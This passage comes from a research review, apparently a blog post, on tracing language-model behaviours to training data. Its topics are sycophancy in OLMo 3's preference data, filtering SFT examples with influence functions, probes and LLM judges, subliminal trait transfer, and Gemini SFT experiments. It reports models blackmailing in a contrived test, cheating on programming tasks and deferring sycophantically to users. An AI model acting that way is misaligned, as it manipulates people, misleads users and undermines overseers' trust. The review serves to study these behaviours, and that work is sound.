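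Activation-based filtering also failed, but Blank and colleagues' version differs from the original. Xiao and Aranguri ran the SFT model on both sets of responses, whereas Blank and colleagues ran the DPO model on its own responses. Part of their vector may therefore reflect the changed weights rather than the changed behavior, which could make the ranking less accurate.

They also tried logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It uses a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes the unwanted behavior. For each response, the method measures how much the instruction raises its log-probability:

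$$
\Delta(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)
$$

A pair's weight is $\Delta$ for the chosen response minus $\Delta$ for the rejected one, divided by their combined length in tokens. If the instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 0.5, and each has 20 tokens, the weight is 1.5/40, or 0.0375. Pairs with high weights should train the model to act as if it had received the instruction.

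The choice of instruction matters. Telling the SFT model that it yields to social pressure raised its rate of changed answers from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions, while telling it instead that it is extremely sycophantic raised the rate by less than one percentage point.

Even with the better instruction, the 25,000 delta learning pairs with the highest weights raised sycophantic agreement little more than random pairs did. In 12 comparisons with the hyperparameters that Aden-Ali and colleagues recommend, the increase was less than 3 points. With OLMo 3's own settings, the pairs made no difference, and removing them from the data didn't reduce sycophantic agreement either. The method scores only the first 20 tokens of each response, so it would miss a signal that comes later.

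### How neutral pairs can add up

As a simplified case, suppose each of the 125,000 delta learning pairs pushes the student toward giving in by nearly the same tiny amount. These pushes add up over training, but a reader looking at any single pair would see two ordinary answers of different quality. No ranking of the pairs would help, because the highest-ranked 25,000 would have nearly the same effect as any other 25,000.

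This is plausible with delta learning because the same two models wrote every pair, so any consistent difference between them, perhaps a more accommodating tone, appears throughout the data. In the judged pairs, different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses from one pair to the next, so more of these differences should cancel out.

This explanation only works if the pairs push equally hard. If some pushed much harder than others, an accurate ranking would reveal them, even if every pair looked harmless to a reader.

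Training on random subsets of the delta learning pairs helps to interpret the failed searches:

| Random delta learning pairs | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from this part of the data, about 65,000 would have remained, which the table suggests is enough to keep the rate near 30%. So if contributions were equal, we would expect what happened: removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy.

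Blank and colleagues find that the rate of sycophancy grows with the amount of data in much the same way as the student's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. That conclusion is too strong, because the runs with reversed teachers used the same method and almost eliminated sycophancy on this test.

### Does preference data reward agreement?

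A competing explanation is that preference data rewards agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia argue that if preferred responses tend to match the user's view, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training against that reward then makes the model agree with users more, even if no single example looks sycophantic. Under this explanation, the signal would also be spread across many examples, so the failed filtering doesn't rule it out.

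To test it, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each response in OLMo 3's preference data endorses the user's stance, without showing it which responses were chosen. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was almost the same for chosen responses (0.501) and rejected ones (0.511).

The results depended mainly on whether the user was right. When only one response endorsed the user's stance, it was the chosen response 87% of the time if the stance was true and 11% of the time if it was false. Only about 400 of the roughly 260,000 pairs reward endorsing a false claim over not endorsing it, while more than 3,000 do the opposite. If the student learned directly from these examples, DPO should have made it less sycophantic.

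This is good evidence against the simplest form of the account for this dataset. But the ratings cover agreement with a stance in the user's message, and a model giving up its earlier answer may be a different behavior. OLMo 3's preferences also come from model size and a language model judge, so the result doesn't show what human preferences reward. A direct test would remove the pairs that differ in agreement, or swap their labels, and repeat DPO.

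### The dispute over training stages

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's open model SmolLM3 3B on three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when a user argues for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a view the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct advice. All scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

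| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
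| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Every SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO and Tülu 3 mostly becomes less so. They disagree more about how much sycophancy exists before DPO, and the wording of the objections accounts for much of that disagreement. SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and some add invented evidence or a fake citation. Half of them come before the question, so the model has not yet given an answer.

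Blank and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 show that a researcher could blame either training stage for sycophancy, depending on which objections the test uses. When the objections name no alternative, the SFT model's sycophancy rate is 40% of the DPO model's. When they name a wrong option, it is 101%, with the same checkpoints and questions.

Expressing the SFT score as a share of the final score can also make the SFT stage look more important than it is. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral, because a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. OLMo 3's SFT score is 85% of its final score, but its distance from neutral is only 68% of the final distance. Most of the remaining increase comes from reinforcement learning, which adds 11.7 points. The general chat in that stage might reward agreement, but testing this would require rerunning the stage without it.

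Yang and colleagues also scored the training data with an activation direction that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. Examples from SFT and preference training had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 is trained on about 17 times as many examples during SFT, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from that stage. The researchers treat this as suggestive rather than proof of a cause.

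Even that may be an overestimate, because the direction may respond partly to friendly wording. Synthetic math problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson" are among the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Strengthening the direction in OLMo 3 hardly changed how sycophantic its responses were. Counting examples is also a poor guide to the effect of preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones.

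The study contains no reruns, and its SFT result may have an earlier cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other assistants wrote much of the SFT data and that preference training may have made those assistants sycophantic.

### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

A third study separates two behaviors that participants in the dispute often conflate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 but not OLMo 3. In some tests they put a claim about the answer before the question, and in others they objected after the model had answered.

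For claims, they measured both whether the model's answer changed and how far the model moved toward the suggested answer. The gap is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces that gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is ln 8, or about 2.1, so a push of 1.5 isn't enough to change the answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 20%, the gap is only about 0.9, and the same push changes the answer.

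Post-training widened the gaps by a factor of about 2 to 20. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even though the claim moves it just as far. This could help explain why SycEval scores fell from base to SFT in all three of Yang and colleagues' model families.

Base models already respond to claims, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims across their models and datasets, and the base model and the released model ranked the two claims the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Part of this apparent deference comes from merely mentioning an option, since "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

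The results were different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model that could be compared with its base gave in more often, even at equal levels of certainty. OLMo 2 couldn't be compared because its base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Tülu 3 gave in most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2's rate rose at every stage. However, Yao and colleagues cite a study in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a similar challenge.

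When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models followed the suggestion on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, the range was 12% to 52%.

The studies suggest that pretraining already makes models responsive to claims, and that SFT makes them somewhat willing to abandon an answer when a user objects. Preference training can then make them more or less willing, depending on its data. Only Blank and colleagues changed the data and retrained, so their work gives the best causal evidence, but it covers one training stage and mainly one kind of objection. Repeating SFT with regenerated responses, and testing the resulting models with both kinds of objection, would show whether the teacher models matter as much in SFT as in preference training.

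The OLMo 2 results also weaken Blank and colleagues' suggestion that developers let a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models to avoid spreading sycophancy. OLMo 2's preference data came from such a pool, yet OLMo 2 7B gave in 46% of the time in their test, more than any of the other eight teachers.

### Adding data against sycophancy

Developers can also add examples that teach a model to resist sycophancy. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google turned public language datasets into true or false claims and added a fictional user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, regardless of whether it was true. The correct response depended only on the claim. The researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge without the user's opinion, since those might have taught it to guess. A short fine-tuning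 run on the remaining examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow a user's opinion.

A newer method doesn't require correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues had a model answer a plain prompt, then trained it to give the same response when a misleading suggestion was added. Another version trains the model's activations to match instead of its words. Both reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. Because the responses come from the model being trained, this method is less likely to pass on habits from a different teacher. But it can reinforce a wrong answer the model already gives to the plain prompt.

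These results show that added data can reduce sycophancy, but they don't show that missing data caused it. Both methods mainly address opinions or suggestions in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues' results suggest that resistance to those may not carry over to a later objection. An experimenter could test this by adding such examples to OLMo 3's SFT data, repeating DPO with the original Qwen3 teachers, and checking whether the student still gives in 38% of the time.

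## Filtering instruction examples, and why it often fails

OLMo 3 was still sycophantic after tens of thousands of preference pairs were removed from its training data, and its SFT data seem just as hard to filter. Xiao and Aranguri left open whether their activation-based ranking would work on SFT examples. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested an adapted version of it and three other kinds of ranking on OLMo 3 7B. For six of the seven behaviors they studied, all except refusal, removing the highest-ranked examples had little more effect than removing random ones.

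### A small version of the SFT stage

Rosser and Lee built a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's SFT stage so that they could rerun it many times. They started from the 7B checkpoint saved after mid-training and trained a rank-64 LoRA (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for the reasoning model, Think. The sample kept the proportions of the different kinds of data but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

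This small run produced a rough assistant, though that doesn't show whether it can substitute for the full recipe. The new model separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of responses, compared with 35.2% for the mid-trained model and 99.6% for the published Think model.

Rosser and Lee picked seven behaviors on which the models before and after SFT differed. They wrote 100 test questions for each behavior and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the responses. Then they ranked all 25,000 training examples in four ways:

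- **LLM judge.** Gemini 3 Flash reads each example and rates how much it might encourage the behavior.
- **Probe.** A simple classifier learns to tell the activations of responses that strongly show the behavior from those of responses that show its opposite. Its score for a training example is the rank.
- **Activation shift.** This is the method adapted from Xiao and Aranguri. It measures how far SFT moved the model's activations on a training example in the direction it moved them on questions that bring out the behavior.
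- **EK-FAC.** This method approximates an influence function, a formula for how much a behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

For a training example $z$, the influence is

$$
\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)
$$

where $\phi$ measures the behavior, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the example, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the Hessian $H$ describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model had a single weight, and raising it by 1 would raise the behavior score by 3. If the example's loss gradient is −0.5, training on it pushes the weight up. With a curvature of 2, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.5), or 0.75, so the example should strengthen the behavior. The exact Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model, and EK-FAC replaces it with an approximation.

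For each behavior and ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained checkpoint and repeated the tests. They did the same with the top 25%, and compared both results with those from removing the same number of random examples.

### Results by behavior

| Behavior | Removing top-ranked examples | Training on coding problems alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user | Clearly lower than with random removal | No increase |
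| Telling users that their feelings are valid | Little or no better than random | Appears, but less strongly |
| Bold text and other formatting | Little or no better than random | Appears, but less strongly |
| Presenting both sides of a question | Little or no better than random | Appears |
| Citing ethical frameworks | Little or no better than random, apart from one failed run | Appears |
| Politically liberal answers | Little or no better than random | Appears |
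| Answers friendly to the Chinese government | Little or no better than random | Appears |

The failed run used the probe to choose which examples to remove. Removing the top-ranked examples seemed to make the model cite ethical frameworks less, but it also scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on every other behavior, so it had apparently not learned to act much like an assistant.

Most surprisingly, the model said "your feelings are valid" no less often after the removal of 2,500 examples that a method had picked for this behavior. Only about 0.2% of the examples (50 of 25,000) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". It would help to know how many of those 50 were among the examples removed using each ranking. Deleting all 50 with a keyword search would be an easy extra test.

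Rosser and Lee also removed more and more of the examples the judge had flagged for presenting both sides. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random, so the decline came from having less training data, not from the content of the flagged examples.

Refusal behaved as the experiments with whole safety datasets suggested it would. To check the cause, Rosser and Lee took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems, which alone had not increased refusal. Refusal came back and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. The flagged examples can therefore produce refusal when added to a different dataset. But a quarter of the original dataset is over 6,000 examples, and many of them are probably ordinary chat. Adding the same number of random examples instead would show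 how much of the effect comes from the refusals.

### Planted bad advice

Filtering could have failed because the rankings were bad, so Rosser and Lee ran a positive control. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each ranking method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o judge 100 responses to each of eight questions.

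| Ranking | Bad-advice examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe work here, so their failures on OLMo's own data can't come from a basic fault in Rosser and Lee's implementation. But this control is much easier than the real task, because half of the data was bad, all of the bad data was about money, and Rosser and Lee removed half of the dataset instead of a tenth or a quarter.

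A method can also do well on the control by recognizing bad advice, which is not quite the same as finding causes. The planted examples both resemble the behavior and teach it, but in an ordinary SFT dataset, the examples that resemble a behavior may not be the ones that teach it. A judge that reads one example at a time could not detect the difference.

The judge's instructions may have made this worse. Rosser and Lee changed only the description of the behavior in the prompt, so they always told the judge to look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. Those are sensible signs of sycophancy but poor signs of heavy formatting.

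EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 800 responses per model. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that influence functions did worse than methods based on activation directions at filtering out data that causes emergent misalignment.

Yet EK-FAC scores do contain information about OLMo 3's training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B's SFT checkpoint on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and averaged the results of 12 training runs per setting. Training on the full dataset gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%.

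These differences between bad examples could explain why EK-FAC left twice as much misalignment as the activation method in Rosser and Lee's table, even though it removed more of the bad advice. The activation method may have removed the more potent examples, although an unlucky training run could also have produced the difference.

Paulo and colleagues' results also show how filtering can fail even with a good ranking. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, caused at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. The examples left after removing the top-ranked ones are still enough to teach the behavior, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data. But ordinary data can apparently dilute the effect. In Rosser and Lee's control, the judge left 163 bad examples among 5,837 ordinary ones, and none of the tested answers was misaligned.

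### Coding problems and bold text

Rosser and Lee trained the mid-trained checkpoint on only the coding problems from the SFT data, and in another run on only the reasoning and science problems. These runs don't require ranking examples, so attribution errors can't affect them. Most of the seven behaviors still appeared. After training on only the coding problems, the model gave more liberal answers to political questions and presented both sides more often.

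This helps explain why the filtering failed. If coding problems alone can bring out both-sides framing, removing the examples that openly present both sides will not prevent it, even with a perfect ranking.

Rosser and Lee also tried editing examples instead of removing them. They report that when they stripped every bold marker from the training data and retrained the model, it used bold text in as many responses as before. Bold text is easy to find and delete, so this looked like strong evidence against the idea that SFT examples teach formatting directly.

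Readers of the post questioned the result. One attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold text from the right data did reduce the behavior. This reader thought the original experiment had edited only the coding problems. If so, the model could still have learned to use bold text from the chat examples, and the null result would be much less surprising. But the post describes the edit as covering the training data in general, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

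The same reader could not reproduce the original gap, in which the share of responses with bold text rose from 29% before SFT to 96% after it. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold text 69% of the time when the prompt had the usual chat format. Different test questions may explain the discrepancy, and the reader warned that the replication could contain errors and asked for the code. If the higher figure is right, most of the formatting habit was present before SFT.

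Another reader thought the post's title claimed too much, and the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to the filtering of pretraining data.

### Taught by SFT or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. Nearly every SFT example may push the model slightly toward the behavior, so that no small set is responsible. Or mid-training may already have taught the model an assistant character with all of these habits, which SFT only brings out. The rankings may also have missed the responsible examples, though the control makes this less likely.

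The mid-training data make the assistant explanation believable. Ettinger and colleagues list 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's SFT data in OLMo 3's mid-training mix, in about 1.45 million documents, nearly 60 times the number of examples in Rosser and Lee's SFT run. The mix also includes 5 billion tokens of Flan, an older collection of instruction data, and over 6 billion tokens of written-out reasoning.

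To see which behaviors the mid-trained model already had, Rosser and Lee helped it act like an assistant. In one test, they started its reasoning with "Okay," and in another, they counted only the responses that a judge considered usable answers. The mid-trained model's scores moved toward those of the SFT model. Little of the difference between the two models remained for presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks and the two political behaviors. A clear difference remained for using bold text, validating feelings and refusing, the same three behaviors that training on coding problems produced weakly or not at all.

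In a further test, the mid-trained model continued responses that an SFT model had started, each cut off just before the behavior appeared. The mid-trained model usually showed the behavior, except for validating feelings and refusing. This is weaker evidence, because the opening may already lead toward the behavior. For example, a response that begins by setting out one side of a debate will probably go on to the other.

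In the best test, Rosser and Lee left out mid-training by repeating the SFT run from the checkpoint saved before it. They trained four times as long to get a coherent assistant. Each explanation predicts a different result for this rerun.

If the behaviors came from mid-training, a model fine-tuned from the earlier checkpoint would have to learn them from the SFT data, so filtering that data should work better and training only on coding problems should produce less of the behaviors. Filtering did work somewhat better, mainly for validated feelings at 10% removal, and models trained on one narrow kind of data fell somewhat further short of the model trained on the full sample. But the assistant still showed mostly the same behaviors without mid-training, so mid-training can't be their only source. Some may come from chatbot text in the pretraining data.

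If every SFT example teaches the behavior a little, filtering should fail from either checkpoint, because the SFT data are the same. Filtering mostly did fail, but two results count against the strictest version of this explanation. Filtering partly worked for validated feelings, and the coding-only models had a larger shortfall, which suggests that coding problems teach only part of the behavior.

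Bad rankings would also make filtering fail from both checkpoints. The improvement from the earlier checkpoint suggests the rankings contain at least some useful information. And bad rankings can't explain why coding problems bring out political opinions.

All these comparisons are weaker than they look because the small SFT run produced a limited assistant. A judge considered only 49% of its responses usable, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Rosser and Lee note that models with lower behavior scores often had lower assistant scores too. A filter could therefore seem to reduce a behavior just by making the model less coherent, as happened in the failed probe run. The two sets of runs also differ in that one started from an earlier checkpoint and trained for longer.

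I think mid-training is the most likely source of the political and both-sides behaviors, given the coding-only runs and how little SFT seems to add. Validating feelings doesn't fit this account, because SFT seems to have taught that habit, yet filtering barely affected it in the mid-trained model. One reader combined the explanations, suggesting that many examples may contain faint cues to a certain kind of assistant and that the model learns the habit as part of that character.

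### When the signal is in the tokens

If the cues are faint and scattered, removing whole examples may be the wrong edit. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which training data carry a trait that no reader could see. A teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for dogs, writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a student trained on that text acquires the trait.

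The researchers divided the examples into ten groups by attribution score, trained a student on each group, and averaged the results over ten runs. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, students trained on the highest and lowest groups differed by no more than noise for two of the three animals. The same methods worked much better for Qwen2.5 3B, one of the other models, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the difference.

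Scoring individual tokens was more reliable. When some students learned only from the tokens EK-FAC scored highest and others only from those it scored lowest, the two groups differed in every model and for every animal. Token scores probably work better because the signal comes from a few tokens scattered across many examples, and averaging over a whole example hides them.

Anyone can see bold text, so Rosser and Lee's behaviors are not hidden in this way. Still, a natural next experiment would be to leave the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss and keep the rest of each example, which would also avoid shrinking an already small dataset.

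### Gemini and its teacher models

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar failures with Gemini in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The two projects are partly connected, because the post refers to forthcoming MATS work with the same finding.

The team cared about SFT because of an earlier result. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on Gemini's SFT data, with no further training. These models behaved much like the released ones in tests of unsafe responses, over-refusal, cheating on programming tasks and awareness of being tested.

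The team does not extend this claim to other model families. It would be wrong for Tülu 3, whose refusal of jailbreak prompts fell sharply after SFT. One reader pointed out that the comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Another suggested that Gemini's later safety training may simply be weak.

The follow-up post concerns three behaviors that Gemini shows after SFT. Gemini expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. It sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarizes documents dated 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The team proposed seven hypotheses for why filtering such behaviors out of SFT data fails.

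| Hypothesis | Why the behavior survives filtering | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | Mild examples escape the filter and the model extends them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated text from a model with the same starting weights transmits the trait | Unlikely in this form |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form |
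| Persona from post-training | The remaining data still fit an assistant that has the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so pretraining habits take over | Possible for negative emotion only |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts causes the trait, whoever answers them | Possible for negative emotion only |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |

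To test these, the team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. One set was the responses already in the data, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set.

The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but it largely stopped doing both when trained on OLMo's. The prompts and the base model were the same, so the responses must have made the difference, as Blank and colleagues found for sycophancy in preference data. The Kimi and GLM students also tended to resemble their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

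A model can only blackmail if it notices the opportunity, so a less capable student could look safer than it is. The student trained on OLMo's responses noticed slightly less often, but it also blackmailed least often when it did notice, which suggests a real change in its behavior.

The team counts the transfer from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two models have different starting weights. That is reasonable under the narrow definition in the table. But some other kind of subtle transfer remains possible, because *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a trait that passed between unrelated models and persisted after the training data was filtered and paraphrased.

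### Replacing responses or dropping them

The most useful experiment compares replacing responses with removing examples. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. Training the student on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's responses to the rest was enough to make it doubt the date, and swapping the two sources removed the doubt. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other responses, the doubt remained. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts involving role-play.

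The post calls these sets of prompts both sufficient and necessary. Sufficient seems right, but a cause isn't necessary in the usual sense if deleting it leaves the outcome unchanged. Replacing a response, like relabeling a preference pair, also teaches the model something new. OLMo's responses to the date prompts may teach the student to accept the date it reads, which could override whatever Gemini's other responses teach. The team acknowledges that replacement changes the model more than removal does.

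For a developer who wants to remove a behavior, this suggests writing better responses to the relevant prompts instead of deleting those examples. It also gives a reason filters fail even when they find the right examples. Without examples that clearly show how to handle dates, the student falls back on what the rest of Gemini's responses imply.

Random mixtures of the two sets of responses support the idea that many examples contribute. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. A smaller share was enough to produce blackmail, and the blackmail results were noisier.

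The role-play explanation for blackmail is less certain. The team chose most of the prompt sets by guessing what might matter, and almost all of them affected blackmail. Blackmail increased when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where one of the two responses was a refusal. Role-play may be one of many causes of the behavior.

Outsiders can't rerun these experiments because Google hasn't released the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini's SFT data. But they could use the same design with OLMo, whose prompts are public. They could train OLMo 3's checkpoint from before mid-training on responses from two open teacher models, one of which often tells users that their feelings are valid, and then compare dropping the relevant prompts with replacing the responses to them.

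## How much results vary between training runs

Many of the comparisons so far use one training run per edit. Whether to trust them depends on how much the result would change if someone repeated the run. Only a few studies have measured that.

### Four sources of variation

If a team repeats a retraining experiment without changing the training data, the harmful response rate could still change for four reasons. A new training seed produces a somewhat different model. The same model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. Different test prompts might be easier or harder to refuse. And the judge sometimes marks a harmless response as harmful, or the reverse.

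Leaving the judge aside, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\text{rate}) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{PR}
$$

for a test with $P$ prompts and $R$ responses to each. The three $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations between seeds, between prompts, and between responses to one prompt. More prompts shrink the last two terms and more responses shrink only the last. No amount of testing shrinks the first, because it takes another training run to get another draw from it.

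If both models in a comparison answer the same prompts, most of the variation due to prompts cancels out, since a prompt that is hard for one model to refuse is usually hard for the other. This variation matters more when judging whether the result would hold on other prompts.

Xiao and Aranguri describe their error bars as bootstrap intervals over prompts. To compute one, a program draws 120 prompts at random from the 120 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. All of these rates come from the same trained model, so the interval can't show how much the rate would change with a different training seed.

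These intervals also seem too narrow for what they are meant to cover. For a model with a harmful response rate of 8.18%, random variation in sampling 12,000 independent responses gives an interval of ±0.49 percentage points, the same as the published one. The other published intervals are about as wide as this calculation gives, or narrower. An interval that included variation between prompts could be that narrow only if nearly every prompt had the same harmful response rate, which is unlikely for requests from real users.

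### Sampling and judging

A model's answer to a harmful request can change when the request is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 such requests to four assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of words is). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

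The "random seeds" in this study are sampling seeds. Larsen didn't retrain any models, so the flips show how much results vary for a fixed model. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of the requests flipped, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the flips at temperature 0 to tiny numerical differences between runs on the same hardware and to inconsistent judging.

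Changes in the responses to single requests mostly average out over a large test. Even if 28% of the 876 requests were equally likely to get a harmful or harmless response, the overall harmful rate, with one response per request, would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. On a test of 50 prompts, like the ones Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand, the standard deviation would be 3.7 points.

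Judge errors are harder to average out because a judge can make the same mistake every time. When Larsen had two judges label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the requests flipped with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

The true rate of harmful responses can be uncertain even when a person agrees with most of the judge's labels. Xiao and Aranguri had a person check 250 responses that their judge had marked as harmful and 250 that it had marked as clean. The person agreed with 90.6% of the labels, which leaves 47 disagreements. If all 47 were false alarms, the unedited model's true rate would be about 6.2% instead of the judge's 7.63%. If all 47 were harmful responses that the judge missed, it would be about 25%, because the clean group represents more than 90% of the model's responses. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between. This uncertainty affects the estimated level of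 harm much more than the comparison between two models, as long as the judge makes the same errors on both.

### Differences between training seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separates repeated tests of one model from tests of models trained with different seeds. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets with no safety examples, using five seeds for each combination and saving the model after each of five passes over the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

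The widest gap they highlight, from 0.73 to 0.82, is for the Llama model after four passes over one dataset. Five draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. Response sampling would contribute at most 2 points for 440 single responses, so most of the variation must come from training. But this is the most extreme of many settings, and the typical noise is smaller. Fine-tuning also raised harmfulness substantially in every setting, so the main finding didn't depend on the random seed.

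The temperature results were less certain. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at a higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with a single fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

Lambert and colleagues ran Tülu 3's SFT stage with several seeds and found that performance "noticeably varies". Average scores over twelve benchmarks ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the five 8B models and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the three 70B models. A single score, such as safety, can vary more than the average.

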